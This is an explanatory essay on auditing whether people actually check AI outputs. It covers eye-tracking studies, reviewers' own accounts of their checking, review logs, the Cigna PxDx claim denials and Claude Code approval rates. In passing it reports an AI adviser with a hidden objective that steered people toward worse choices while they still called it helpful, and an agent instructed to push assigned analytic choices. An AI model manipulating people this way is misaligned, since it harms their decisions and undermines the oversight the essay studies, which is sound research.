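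The same summary reports that radiologists tended to examine more of the breast before switching on the markers, then concentrated on the marked regions. They read low-risk examinations faster and medium-high-risk ones more slowly. In RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers explains that a low score "likely reassured" radiologists and that a high one prompted a second, more careful look.

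A search like this saves effort by letting the radiologist spend more of the half a minute or so available per examination where a cancer is likely. It works as long as the AI's marks are a good guide to where the cancers are. Wolfe points out in an editorial, quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that the AI alone did better than the radiologists who used it, so following it was usually wise. But when the AI misses a cancer, a radiologist who searches this way spends less time looking at the place where it is.

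A little arithmetic shows how the gain and the loss combine. Let m be the share of cancers that the AI marks. Then

overall catch rate = m × (catch rate on marked cancers) + (1 − m) × (catch rate on unmarked cancers).

Suppose a radiologist working alone catches 80% of cancers, and with AI catches 95% of the cancers it marks but only 40% of those it misses. If the AI marks 90% of cancers, the overall catch rate rises to 89.5%. If it marks 65%, as it did in Taib's test set, the rate falls to about 76%. The AI must mark roughly 73% for the radiologist to do as well as when working alone. The radiologist behaves the same way in every case, so a gaze recording could look identical whether the AI was helping or harming. To find out whether people are checking the AI, an auditor has to measure the catch rate on its mistakes separately.

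The timing of the AI's answer also affects what reviewers find. In an experiment on rare cancers in mammograms, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched before seeing the computer's cues than when the cues were there from the start. Where the cue was correct, however, those who searched first missed 11% of cancers, while those who saw it immediately missed 6%. Early cues helped people find the cancers the computer had marked but made them more likely to miss others.

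### Differences between readers

Reviewers can search more of an image when they believe an AI has marked it. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with boxes around suspected nodules and then, at least two weeks later, without them. The radiologists believed that an AI had drawn the boxes, but the researchers had arranged them to have a sensitivity and specificity of 80%. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists' gaze reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner than it did without the box. But they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

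Another 12 X-rays contained a nodule but no box. Together, the three radiologists made 20 correct readings out of 36 without the AI display and 17 with it. The decline came from one radiologist, who went from eight correct readings out of 12 to two, while the other two improved slightly.

The radiologist who relied so heavily on the boxes was also the fastest, with a median of 5.2 seconds on the correctly boxed X-rays compared with 14.6 and 13.2 for the others. An auditor could not have used that speed to tell reliance on the boxes from independent work, because the same radiologist was just as quick without boxes, at 4.4 seconds. Working without them, this radiologist found 79% of all the nodules, more than either colleague, but with many more false alarms. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only on the correctly boxed nodules, so they did not test whether gaze would have been a better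 guide than speed on the unboxed ones.

Experience may affect how much an AI changes a reader's search. In *The Impact of AI on Eye Gaze Patterns in Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, Belde, Kapaj and colleagues tracked the eye movements of six novice radiology residents and six expert chest radiologists as they read 50 chest X-rays before they had AI support, while they had it, and after it was removed. The researchers divided each image into 49 squares and listed the squares in the order each reader looked at them. They compared these sequences by counting how many squares they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into another. Fewer changes, adjusted for sequence length, meant more systematic viewing.

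The novices viewed the images less systematically with AI and did not return to their earlier pattern afterwards. The experts' viewing did not change significantly. Both groups went through the conditions in the same order, so tiredness or familiarity alone would not easily explain the difference, but each group had only six people. Belde and colleagues conclude that AI disrupted the novices' search. But AI annotations appear in different places on different images, so anyone who looks at them will follow a less regular path, and that path may still include everything important. A stable path also does not show that experts are immune to an AI's mistakes, given what happened to Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years in the job.

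### Checking a draft against the image

Reviewers of AI-written reports have to look at both the draft and the evidence for it. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists’ Gaze*, Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025) placed a report form on the left of the screen and a chest X-ray on the right, and measured gaze on each side. Eight readers, from medical students to residents with several years' experience, each reported on 35 X-rays in free text, on a standard form, and on the same form already filled in by an AI. They could accept the AI's entries or change them.

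The readers averaged 37 seconds per X-ray with the standard form and 25 seconds with the prefilled one. Their agreement with a panel of six expert radiologists improved from 0.60 to 0.71 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The gaze measures tended to be lower with the prefilled form, but none differed significantly, and eight readers may be too few to detect a modest difference.

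The AI's own entries scored 0.81, so these readers would have done better by accepting everything. Khoobi and colleagues take the gap as a sign that readers engaged critically with the form. The gap does show that readers changed some entries and, on balance, made the reports worse, but not whether they examined the X-ray before accepting the rest. To learn that, researchers would need to compare how long readers looked at the relevant part of the X-ray for wrong and correct entries.

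### Code with an AI label

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers look at code differently when they believe a language model wrote it. The participants were 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years' experience. Each reviewed four Python files, averaging 77 lines, with up to ten minutes for each.

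People wrote all of the code, which the researchers took from open-source projects as they stood before October 2021. In two of each participant's four files, a label attributed one or two passages to a fictional AI tool called CodeForgeAI and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without, so differences in the code could not explain differences in gaze.

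The researchers measured how long people examined a passage by total fixation time, and how thoroughly by the length of the saccades (eye jumps) between fixations. Short saccades suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked longer at labelled code. The label added about five seconds to an average of 15 on one six-line passage, and about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a more complex 25-line passage. It made little difference on very short passages. Saccades stayed about the same length with or without the label.

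In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 participants said they had applied the same approach and criteria to all the code, although they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. The other 12 said they had looked for different things. Those who trusted AI more tended to check its style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logic. Many participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but this did not show in their saccades. Khojah and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how carefully developers intend to review AI-written code and how carefully they do.

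The evidence that participants spent extra time is stronger than the evidence that their scrutiny stayed the same. A developer who reads a function line by line twice will double their fixation time without changing the length of their saccades, and may well find a fault on the second reading that they missed on the first. The researchers planted faults in the files but did not score whether participants found them, so the experiment cannot show whether the extra time was useful. Participants may also have spent some of that time on the prompt, which appeared only with the label. Fourteen said they had used it, and some of them looked back and forth between the prompt and the code to check that the two matched.

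Yabesi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *An Eye for Trust*, found a similar mismatch between what reviewers did and what they reported when 37 students reviewed fixes to a large Java program. Labelling a fix as high or low priority changed how long the students spent on it and how they distributed their gaze, but the students did not report that priority had influenced their decisions.

The label in Khojah's experiment made people look longer, whereas Taib's readers made slightly fewer fixations when the AI missed a cancer. These results are compatible because labeling code as AI-written gives the reviewer a possible reason for suspicion, while an unmarked mammogram suggests that another reader has checked the image and found nothing. A reviewer of AI-written code might behave more like Taib's readers if a second AI had already checked the code and reported no problems.

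### What carries over to documents, diffs and commands

Gaze data is better evidence that a reviewer skipped text than that they skipped part of an X-ray, because peripheral vision can reveal an abnormality but not the wording of a paragraph. If a reviewer's eyes never came near a paragraph of an AI-written contract, the reviewer almost certainly did not read it during that review. They may have had a good reason, such as having read the same standard clause the day before.

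It is harder to show that someone understood what they looked at. People can read every line of a page and take none of it in. Dwell-time thresholds from radiology do not help, because half a second on a nodule has no equivalent for a sentence or a function. Even a standard time per line would be misleading. In Khojah's files, a five-line temperature conversion was much simpler than a six-line passage with nested conditions.

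A fault in text may also depend on how separate passages relate. Readers build up a text's meaning largely in order, so a sentence on page nine may be wrong only because it contradicts a definition on page two. One function in Khojah's experiment converted Celsius to kelvin, but the description beneath its name mentioned Fahrenheit. A reviewer could look at each line for a long time and still miss the mismatch without comparing them. To measure inspection of such a fault, researchers would have to look for movements between the relevant lines as well as time spent on either one.

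Omissions are even harder to study. When an AI misses a tumour, the tumour is still in the mammogram, so a researcher can draw a boundary around it and measure whether anyone looked there. But if an AI-written discharge summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the summary has no spot where the reviewer should have looked. The same is true of a diff (a display of the lines that a code change adds and removes) when the programmer left out a necessary security check. The division into search, recognition and decision errors requires a target, so it cannot be applied to the summary or the diff alone.

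Sometimes the target is outside the AI's output. The allergy is in the patient's record, so an eye tracker could show whether the reviewer opened the record and read that line, but only if it covers every place the evidence might be. Khojah's participants wrote their comments on a second screen while the tracker was on the first. Each file stood alone and had no tests, so they had little reason to look for evidence elsewhere. Real reviewers often have reason to. Khojah and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bertram and colleagues in which developers who thought a machine had written a code change looked less at the code and more at its tests. Tracking only their gaze on the code would have made those developers seem less careful, when they may have chosen a better way to check it.

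Commands are the most difficult case because they are short. If an AI agent asks permission to delete a folder called "old_results", a developer can read the whole request in one or two fixations, but whether the deletion is safe depends on what the folder contains and whether a backup exists. A developer who put the folder there that morning might properly approve the request after a glance, while another could look at it for ten seconds and still not know what the folder contains.

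## What reviewers say about their own checking

An auditor can ask a developer why they approved a deletion after one glance. The developer might answer that they had created the folder that morning and knew it held nothing important, which an eye tracker could not have shown. Organisations already collect many of these accounts by reviewers of what they did, including signatures under reports, ticked boxes next to "I have reviewed this output", written reasons for decisions and answers to staff surveys.

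A reviewer's account of their own checking is only as good as their knowledge, memory and candour. If a developer wrongly tells an auditor that they read a whole command before approving it, they may not have noticed that they skipped the last option, they may be thinking of a similar command from the week before, or they may remember what happened and not want to admit it. Asking sooner helps with forgetting, and promising anonymity may help with reluctance, but neither helps when the reviewer never noticed what they skipped.

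### Asking people where they looked

In 2016, Võ, Aizenman and Wolfe tested whether people know where they have looked. As Wu and Wolfe describe the experiment, viewers looked at a picture of a scene for three seconds, then saw a new version and had to say what had changed. In a quarter of the trials, the researchers asked them after the first three seconds to click on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They chose 12 because people move their eyes about four times a second.

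The viewers' clicks on where they had looked were more accurate than random clicks, but no more accurate than their guesses about where somebody else might have looked in the same scene. Anyone can guess that a person looking at a picture of an office will probably look at the coffee mug on the desk, and the viewers seem to have reasoned the same way about themselves.

An account built on such reasoning will usually be right. Radiologists normally look at the top of each lung, so a radiologist who says "I looked at the top of each lung" will normally be correct, even with no memory of doing it. The account will be wrong mainly when the radiologist departed from this habit, which is what an auditor wants to find.

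Kok and colleagues (2017) tried to help people remember where they had looked during a search. As people searched, a window on the screen moved with their eyes and highlighted the spot they were looking at. This had only a marginal effect, and people still found it hard to remember. If the only problem had been that they didn't notice their eye movements, the window should have solved it. So forgetting is probably at least part of the problem, and it happens within seconds.

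An auditor would rarely need anyone to recall 12 fixations, though. A doctor probably knows whether they opened a patient's record, even if they couldn't list the lines they read. Wu and Wolfe suggest that radiologists may also have a poor idea of which areas they have examined, particularly in CT scans, where they scroll through a stack of images. That extension of the results is reasonable, but the experiments they cite used brief searches of scenes, not clinical readings.

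### Reasons that came from the agent

A written reason looks like better evidence of checking than a signature, because the reviewer has to produce an argument. The AI company Anthropic tested what such reasons reveal in a randomised trial, summarised in *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). The full paper is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each participant spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how an advice programme had affected farm productivity in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending the programme.

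The analysis involved five decisions on which competent people could disagree. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusting the levels of the outcome | Comparing changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
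| Farms covered | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Discontinue | Roll out |

Participants did not know that a coin flip determined which option their agent would favour for each decision. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, not to alter the data, and to switch sides if the data clearly favoured the other option.

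On the first four decisions, participants chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Some of that agreement was coincidence, since an analyst who would have chosen yield per hectare anyway had an even chance of getting an agent that agreed. Let s be the share of decisions that the coin flip settled, and assume that nobody chose an option just to contradict the agent. Then

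share that matched the agent = s + (1 − s)/2.

Setting this to 86% gives s = 72%, which matches the 72-percentage-point effect that Herdağdelen and colleagues report. In nearly three quarters of the decisions, the analyst would have chosen the other option if the coin had landed the other way.

The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance. But the earlier decisions also shaped the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

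Afterwards, the participants recalled most of their decisions accurately, so they could give an auditor a fairly reliable account of them. Their explanations for those decisions were much less informative. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

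Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The 15% figure is weak support for this, because a person asked to justify a choice will naturally give arguments for it. If difference-in-differences suits the data, that is a good reason to use it no matter who suggested it, and an analyst who gives that reason without mentioning the agent has not denied its influence. The ownership ratings are better evidence, since analysts were asked directly whose recommendation it was. But an analyst who heard a good argument and accepted it might fairly call the conclusion their own.

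The trial undermines the use of a well-argued justification as proof of independent judgment, because most of these analysts would apparently have defended the opposite choice if the agent had argued for it. An employer in Colorado who keeps a hiring manager's written reasons as evidence of independent review could be keeping reasons the manager copied from the AI system. The employer could check by comparing the manager's text with the system's output, but a match would not show whether the manager had thought the argument through before repeating it.

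### Following a suggestion is not failing to inspect it

The 86% figure does not measure rubber-stamping. Both options were defensible by design, so the agent's suggestions had no fault for an inspection to detect. An analyst who studied the case for yield per hectare, found it sound and adopted it would count among the 86%, and so would one who typed "fine" without reading. To tell them apart, the researchers would have needed the agent to sometimes suggest something wrong.

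Other results from the trial suggest that many participants gave the alternatives little thought. KIberblick reports that in 39% of decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about other options. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant stated any. When participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. Persuasion would be compatible with careful inspection and might even require it.

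Going along with this agent was also fairly sensible. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The AI-assisted analyses also took less time, a median of 65 minutes instead of 90. The finished work was better, but these figures don't separate the effect of people checking the agent from the effect of the agent making few mistakes.

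KIberblick reports limits of the trial that are given in the paper. The researchers had told the agent to take sides, they used one task with synthetic data, and the participants knew the statistical methods but not farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An agent without such instructions may push particular choices less, but it would still favor some, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when it had no assigned side. If all of a firm's analysts used it, the firm might mistake their agreement for the independent agreement of several experts.

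### Estate agents and the listing price

*Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes an older experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated asking prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the price influenced their judgments as strongly as it influenced undergraduates'. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgment.

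The agents may have believed what they said. They presumably did consider the neighbourhood and the features, and could remember doing so, but may not have noticed the effect of the price. Requarth favours this reading and argues that with experience they had acquired a more convincing story about why they were unbiased. Another possibility is that the agents were reluctant to admit using the asking price because they have a professional reputation for judging what a house is worth, whereas a student has nothing to lose by admitting it.

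People can miss an influence even when they have little reason to hide it. Requarth also describes a 2026 experiment in *Science Advances* in which participants wrote essays on subjects such as the death penalty while a program offered biased suggestions for completing their sentences. Their attitudes moved towards the views promoted in the suggestions, and most did not notice. Most called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Neither warning them beforehand nor telling them about the bias afterwards changed the effect.

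Researchers could test whether people are hiding an influence or are unaware of it by varying the consequences of an honest answer. If estate agents admitted the influence in an anonymous survey but denied it in front of their employer, they must have known about it. If they denied it in both, they more likely didn't know. The same comparison would work for reviewers of AI outputs, who have even more reason to be guarded because admitting that they approved work unread may mean admitting to misconduct.

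Training may not make reviewers better at judging themselves. In another experiment Requarth describes, participants used ChatGPT to answer questions from the American law school admission test. Those who knew more about AI were more confident about their performance but judged it less accurately. If an organisation sends its reviewers on an AI course and then asks them how well they check, their answers could be more confident but no more reliable.

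### Noticing that the AI has got worse

Organisations also rely on reviewers to report when a system stops working properly. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 participants whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 heart sound recordings, with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered its own classification, and participants read beforehand that it had been 96% accurate in validation.

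The researchers had edited the AI's answers so that they became less accurate over time. The AI was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the researchers also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as a further sign that something was badly wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it, a technique known as cognitive forcing.

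Participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. After the experiment, only six of the 48 (12.5%) mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked explicitly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) reported a decline. Every five recordings, participants had also rated their agreement with the statement "I trust the system" on a five-point scale, where 3 is neutral. The average fell from 3.40 to 3.03, which was still about neutral even though the system was by then giving only wrong answers.

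The participants' decisions did not match their reports. There were only two possible answers, and in the last block the AI always gave the wrong one, so the participants' 58% accuracy in that block was also the rate at which they rejected the AI's answer. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so they were not diagnosing well, but they were far from rubber-stamping, since accepting every answer would have scored zero. Many participants must have overruled the AI several times in ten recordings and still not reported that it had deteriorated.

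A doctor can listen to each heart recording carefully and correct the AI where it seems wrong, yet miss a trend because they aren't counting the corrections. So when reviewers don't complain, an organisation can't infer either that the system is working or that the reviewers have stopped checking. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect a malfunction, since they can monitor the system across many patients.

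The participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. In the group that answered first on their own, accuracy before seeing the AI's answer stayed about the same in all four blocks, but confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than trust in the AI did. The researchers tentatively suggest that the AI's advertised accuracy of 96% led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it. In the last block, this group scored 52% after seeing the AI's answers, which was below its unassisted accuracy, so some participants must have switched from correct answers to wrong ones. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%.

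That result exposes a weakness in Colorado's draft example, in which the decision-maker records a judgment before the AI's output becomes available. The recorded judgment does not show that the final decision was independent, because the decision-maker may abandon it a moment later. But if the organisation keeps both answers, it can at least see how often people changed their answers after seeing the AI's output.

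The percentages of participants who noticed the decline need some caution. Two researchers sorted the open-ended answers and at first agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of about 0.55), then settled their differences by discussion. The study also had no comparison group whose AI stayed reliable, so it can't show how many people report a decline that never happened. Some of the 12 extra people who reported a decline when asked may have been responding to the hint in the question. A system in a real clinic would probably not go from 90% to zero within 40 patients, and a slower decline might be harder to notice.

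People can also rate an AI system highly while it does harm. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues with 233 participants, some of whom took advice from an AI with a hidden objective to promote a worse option. Those participants' preferences shifted towards the worse options by as much as 38 percentage points in decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Between 76% and 87% of them still called the misaligned advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of decision.

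Self-reports can also err in the other direction, by missing an improvement. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) describes a study of 272 people that compared five ways of telling them how well an AI performs. Information about how the AI had done on similar past cases improved their decisions, but they did not report understanding the system any better.

### What a signature adds

Signatures are the most common form of self-report and the least informative, because reviewers usually have only one acceptable answer. Suppose reviewers inspect 700 of 1,000 outputs and approve the other 300 unread. They sign a statement of inspection for each of the 700, but also for 285 of the 300. Of the 985 signed outputs, 71% were inspected, compared with 70% of all outputs. The 15 missing signatures are much better evidence, since nobody inspected any of those outputs.

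A signed statement that the reviewer inspected the output could be stronger evidence if people took signing seriously. A reviewer who would click "approve" on an unread report may hesitate to sign a false statement about having read it, especially if there is a penalty. Requiring a signature would then make people inspect more, so fewer of the signed statements would be false. But a penalty also gives those who skipped the check a stronger reason to hide it.

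Hospitals face the same problem when they require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. The chart can show the same two signatures whether the second nurse works out the dose independently, glances at the syringe while the first nurse reads out the answer, or signs later without having seen it. To find out how often a signature reflects a check, an observer would have to watch the nurses work and compare what they did with what they signed. The observer would need to decide in advance what counts as a check, because an independent calculation and a nod could both pass for one. Nurses might also check more carefully while being watched, so the comparison would probably understate how often they sign without checking on an ordinary shift.

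KIberblick reports that the Anthropic trial's researchers drew a similar lesson for professional work. People treat a signature under a recommendation as evidence of independent judgment, but it is weaker evidence when an agent has shaped the choices behind the recommendation. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) calls a review step that nobody has tested "a signature" and proposes testing reviewers with planted errors.

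### What reviewers can usefully tell an auditor

Asking reviewers about their checking can reveal things only they know, such as why they skipped a step or which part of an output they could not follow. They may also be surprisingly frank when they don't have to defend an approval they signed. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes Google DeepMind's interviews with 12 people who use AI agents. Ten watched their agents to catch errors, but 11 turned to other work, and seven of those went on their phones or social media. One daily user said, "I don't know what it's doing," and later, "I basically trust it."

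An admission like this deserves more weight than an assurance that outputs were inspected, because reviewers have an obvious reason to overstate their checking and little reason to understate it. The admission also points to a cause. A reviewer who can't tell what an agent is doing may need a clearer display, and reminding them to be careful would achieve very little.

Asking people to talk while they work avoids some of the errors they make when recalling it later. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud as they completed a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's work, but finished less of the test. Their commentary might show whether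 someone left a question unfinished because they were stuck or because they were still checking the previous one, which a score alone would not. Talking aloud can change how people work, so it is better for learning how reviewers check than for measuring how often they normally do it.

Reviewers can also explain what they would need to see to check properly. In *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, the research institute Ai2 describes interviews with 17 scientists about what they want to verify when they use AI agents. Someone who has an AI review the literature, for example, needs to know whether it overlooked conflicting evidence or made claims that the cited papers don't support. Someone who hands over a data analysis needs to know which methods the agent used and which files it opened. Much of this evidence lies outside the finished output, so an auditor who asked reviewers first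 would know to record whether they opened the cited papers, not only how long they spent on the summary.

An auditor should also ask reviewers about their workload, and can compare the answer with the hours available. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produce, which is 20 hours for someone on a 40-hour week. If an employee with that workload says they read all of it, the auditor has good reason to doubt them, even without having watched them work. If they say instead that they read the contracts and skim the meeting notes, the auditor has learned where inspection is most likely to be missing.

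## Approval rates, timings and other review logs

If the organisation keeps a review log, an auditor can compare an employee's account with the time logged for each item, not just with the hours in their week. The log doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and it covers every item in the queue. But it records only what happened on a computer, so the auditor has to infer what the reviewer was doing.

### What rubber-stamping looks like in a log

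Auditors can calculate six main measures from a review log. A reviewer who approves everything unread produces a recognisable pattern in each, but a careful reviewer can produce the same pattern.

| Measure | Trace left by rubber-stamping | How a careful reviewer could leave it too |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Close to 100% | The system makes few mistakes |
| Time per item | A few seconds, whatever the length | The items are familiar, or the reviewer read them elsewhere |
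| Evidence opened | Source documents stay closed | The reviewer already knows the case |
| Edits made | None | The drafts need no changes |
| Overrides | None | The system's recommendations are right |
| Drift over a shift | Times fall and approvals rise | The reviewer speeds up with practice, or the hard items came first |

Edits and overrides do not prove inspection either. A doctor can tidy the grammar of an AI-written discharge summary without checking the doses in it, and the log will show an edit. Reviewer B's 20 rejections would count as overrides.

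The approval rate becomes more useful if the auditor has a separate estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers cannot catch more faulty items than they reject in total, so

catch rate ≤ (1 − approval rate) / prevalence.

Suppose a reviewer approves 97% of outputs, and a second team rechecks a sample and estimates that 10% of all outputs are faulty. The reviewer rejected only 3% of outputs, so they caught at most 30% of the faults. If only 2% of outputs were faulty, the rejected 3% could include every fault. A high approval rate therefore shows that a reviewer missed faults only when faults are known to outnumber rejections, and even then the reviewer may have inspected the faulty outputs and failed to recognise the faults.

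An auditor can also put the items in random order, so that late items are about as hard as early ones. This rules out easier items as an innocent explanation for drift. If the reviewer still speeds up during the shift, the reviewer has changed, perhaps because they are tired or have got better at the job.

### What a reading time can rule out

A person reading 240 words a minute needs 150 seconds to read a 600-word output. If a reviewer approves it 8 seconds after opening it, they have had time to read about 32 words. The auditor doesn't need to know the reviewer's exact speed, because even someone reading 600 words a minute would get through only 80 words in 8 seconds.

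The log can therefore rule out a full reading during that visit but cannot confirm one. A reviewer logged at 150 seconds may have read every word, or may have left the window open while doing something else.

A reviewer who approved an output too quickly to have read it all may still have inspected it. If 560 of the 600 words are a template the reviewer knows by heart, the 40 new words take only 10 seconds to read. A lawyer who skims a contract may go straight to the liability clause and reject the contract if that clause is wrong. That lawyer has inspected the contract for one kind of fault but not for others. A fair minimum time should therefore depend on how many words could contain a fault the reviewer is supposed to catch. It should also count earlier visits, since someone who read the output carefully on Monday may need only a moment to approve it on Tuesday.

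The minimum review time is longer when the reviewer must read something else to check the output. If the 600 words summarise a 6,000-word report, reading both takes 27.5 minutes. A reviewer who spends three minutes has had time to read the summary, but not to compare it with the whole report.

Idle time is hard to exclude from review timings. Software can stop the clock after a period without mouse or keyboard activity, but people often read without touching either, so a short cut-off removes real reading time, while a long one includes breaks. Reviewers may also have several outputs open at once. Eight windows left open for an hour add up to eight hours of apparent review, unless the software counts only the one in front.

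How review time changes with output length is more informative than any single review time. A reviewer who averages 12 seconds on both 100-word and 1,000-word outputs can't be reading the long ones to the end. If their time instead rises by about 25 seconds for every extra 100 words, they are probably reading, because time spent on breaks is unlikely to increase with output length.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

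The best-known dispute about review times concerns the American health insurer Cigna and PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis), a system it used to process claims. In 2023, the newsroom ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors were using PxDx to reject claims without opening patients' files. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work across all the doctors involved.

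An average of 1.2 seconds may not be the time a doctor spent on any particular claim. If doctors signed off claims in batches, for example, it would be the time for a batch divided by the number of claims in it. But the number of denials supports the same conclusion without the timings. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) repeats ProPublica's report that a single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month. A doctor who worked 160 hours that month and did nothing else would have had 9.6 seconds for each claim, far too little time to read a medical file.

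Cigna called ProPublica's reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In court, it argued that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how the system works and when Cigna uses it. If a claim fails because its procedure code doesn't match its diagnosis code, a doctor can arguably confirm the mismatch at a glance. But that justifies a very short review only if confirming the mismatch is all the doctor was supposed to do, and the plaintiffs say Cigna had promised its customers that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary.

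In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case proceed. He wrote that the plan's wording did not permit Cigna to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was considering only whether the plaintiffs had made a plausible legal claim, and did not rule on what the doctors had done.

The plaintiffs also cite the results of appeals. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), about 80% of the denials that customers appealed were overturned. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean that 80% of all the denials were wrong.

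The case is set for trial on 30 November 2027. The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August dismissed one plaintiff and left two. Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides reported that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. They proposed that the plaintiffs file their request to represent a wider class of customers by 29 October 2026. A similar class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

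### Alerts that doctors have seen before

Hospital prescribing software produces similar timings. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact with one the patient already takes, the software interrupts with an alert, which the doctor can accept or override. Medical informatics researchers call the time between when the alert appears and when the doctor responds the "alert dwell time".

A doctor who overrides a 40-word alert after two seconds has had time to read about eight words. But the doctor may have seen the same alert for the same patient the day before, and recognising a familiar message takes much less time than reading a new one. The override may also be correct, because doctors sometimes prescribe two interacting drugs on purpose and monitor the patient's blood.

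Researchers can partly tell whether doctors recognize an alert or dismiss it unread by comparing the time they spend on familiar and rare alerts. A doctor who spends two seconds on a common alert and ten on one they have never seen is probably reading the new one. If the doctor spends two seconds on both, familiarity can't explain the quick response to the new one. The comparison is fairest when the alerts are about equally long and serious.

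### Prompts and plans in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, but users reject 39% of these plans.

Anthropic concludes that many users are "clicking through reflexively" when they see a permission prompt. It published the figures in August to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check called auto mode, so it had a reason to stress the weaknesses of human review.

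Users rejected 39% of plans and only 3% of prompts, so general deference to the AI can't explain the 97% approval rate for prompts. But the difference doesn't show that users leave the prompts unread, because a perfect reviewer would produce the same figures if those shares of plans and prompts deserved rejection.

There are good reasons to expect a large difference of that kind. A misunderstanding of the user's request first becomes visible in the plan, and a user may send back a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. Many later prompts cover steps the user has already agreed to in outline. Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe a whole strategy, while a prompt shows one command. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* states that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts, and that they tend to most want to exercise judgment on strategy.

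Approving a command because it seems to belong to an approved plan is sensible if the agent sticks to the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A developer who does this may examine the plan closely and still approve without inspection the one command that departs from it.

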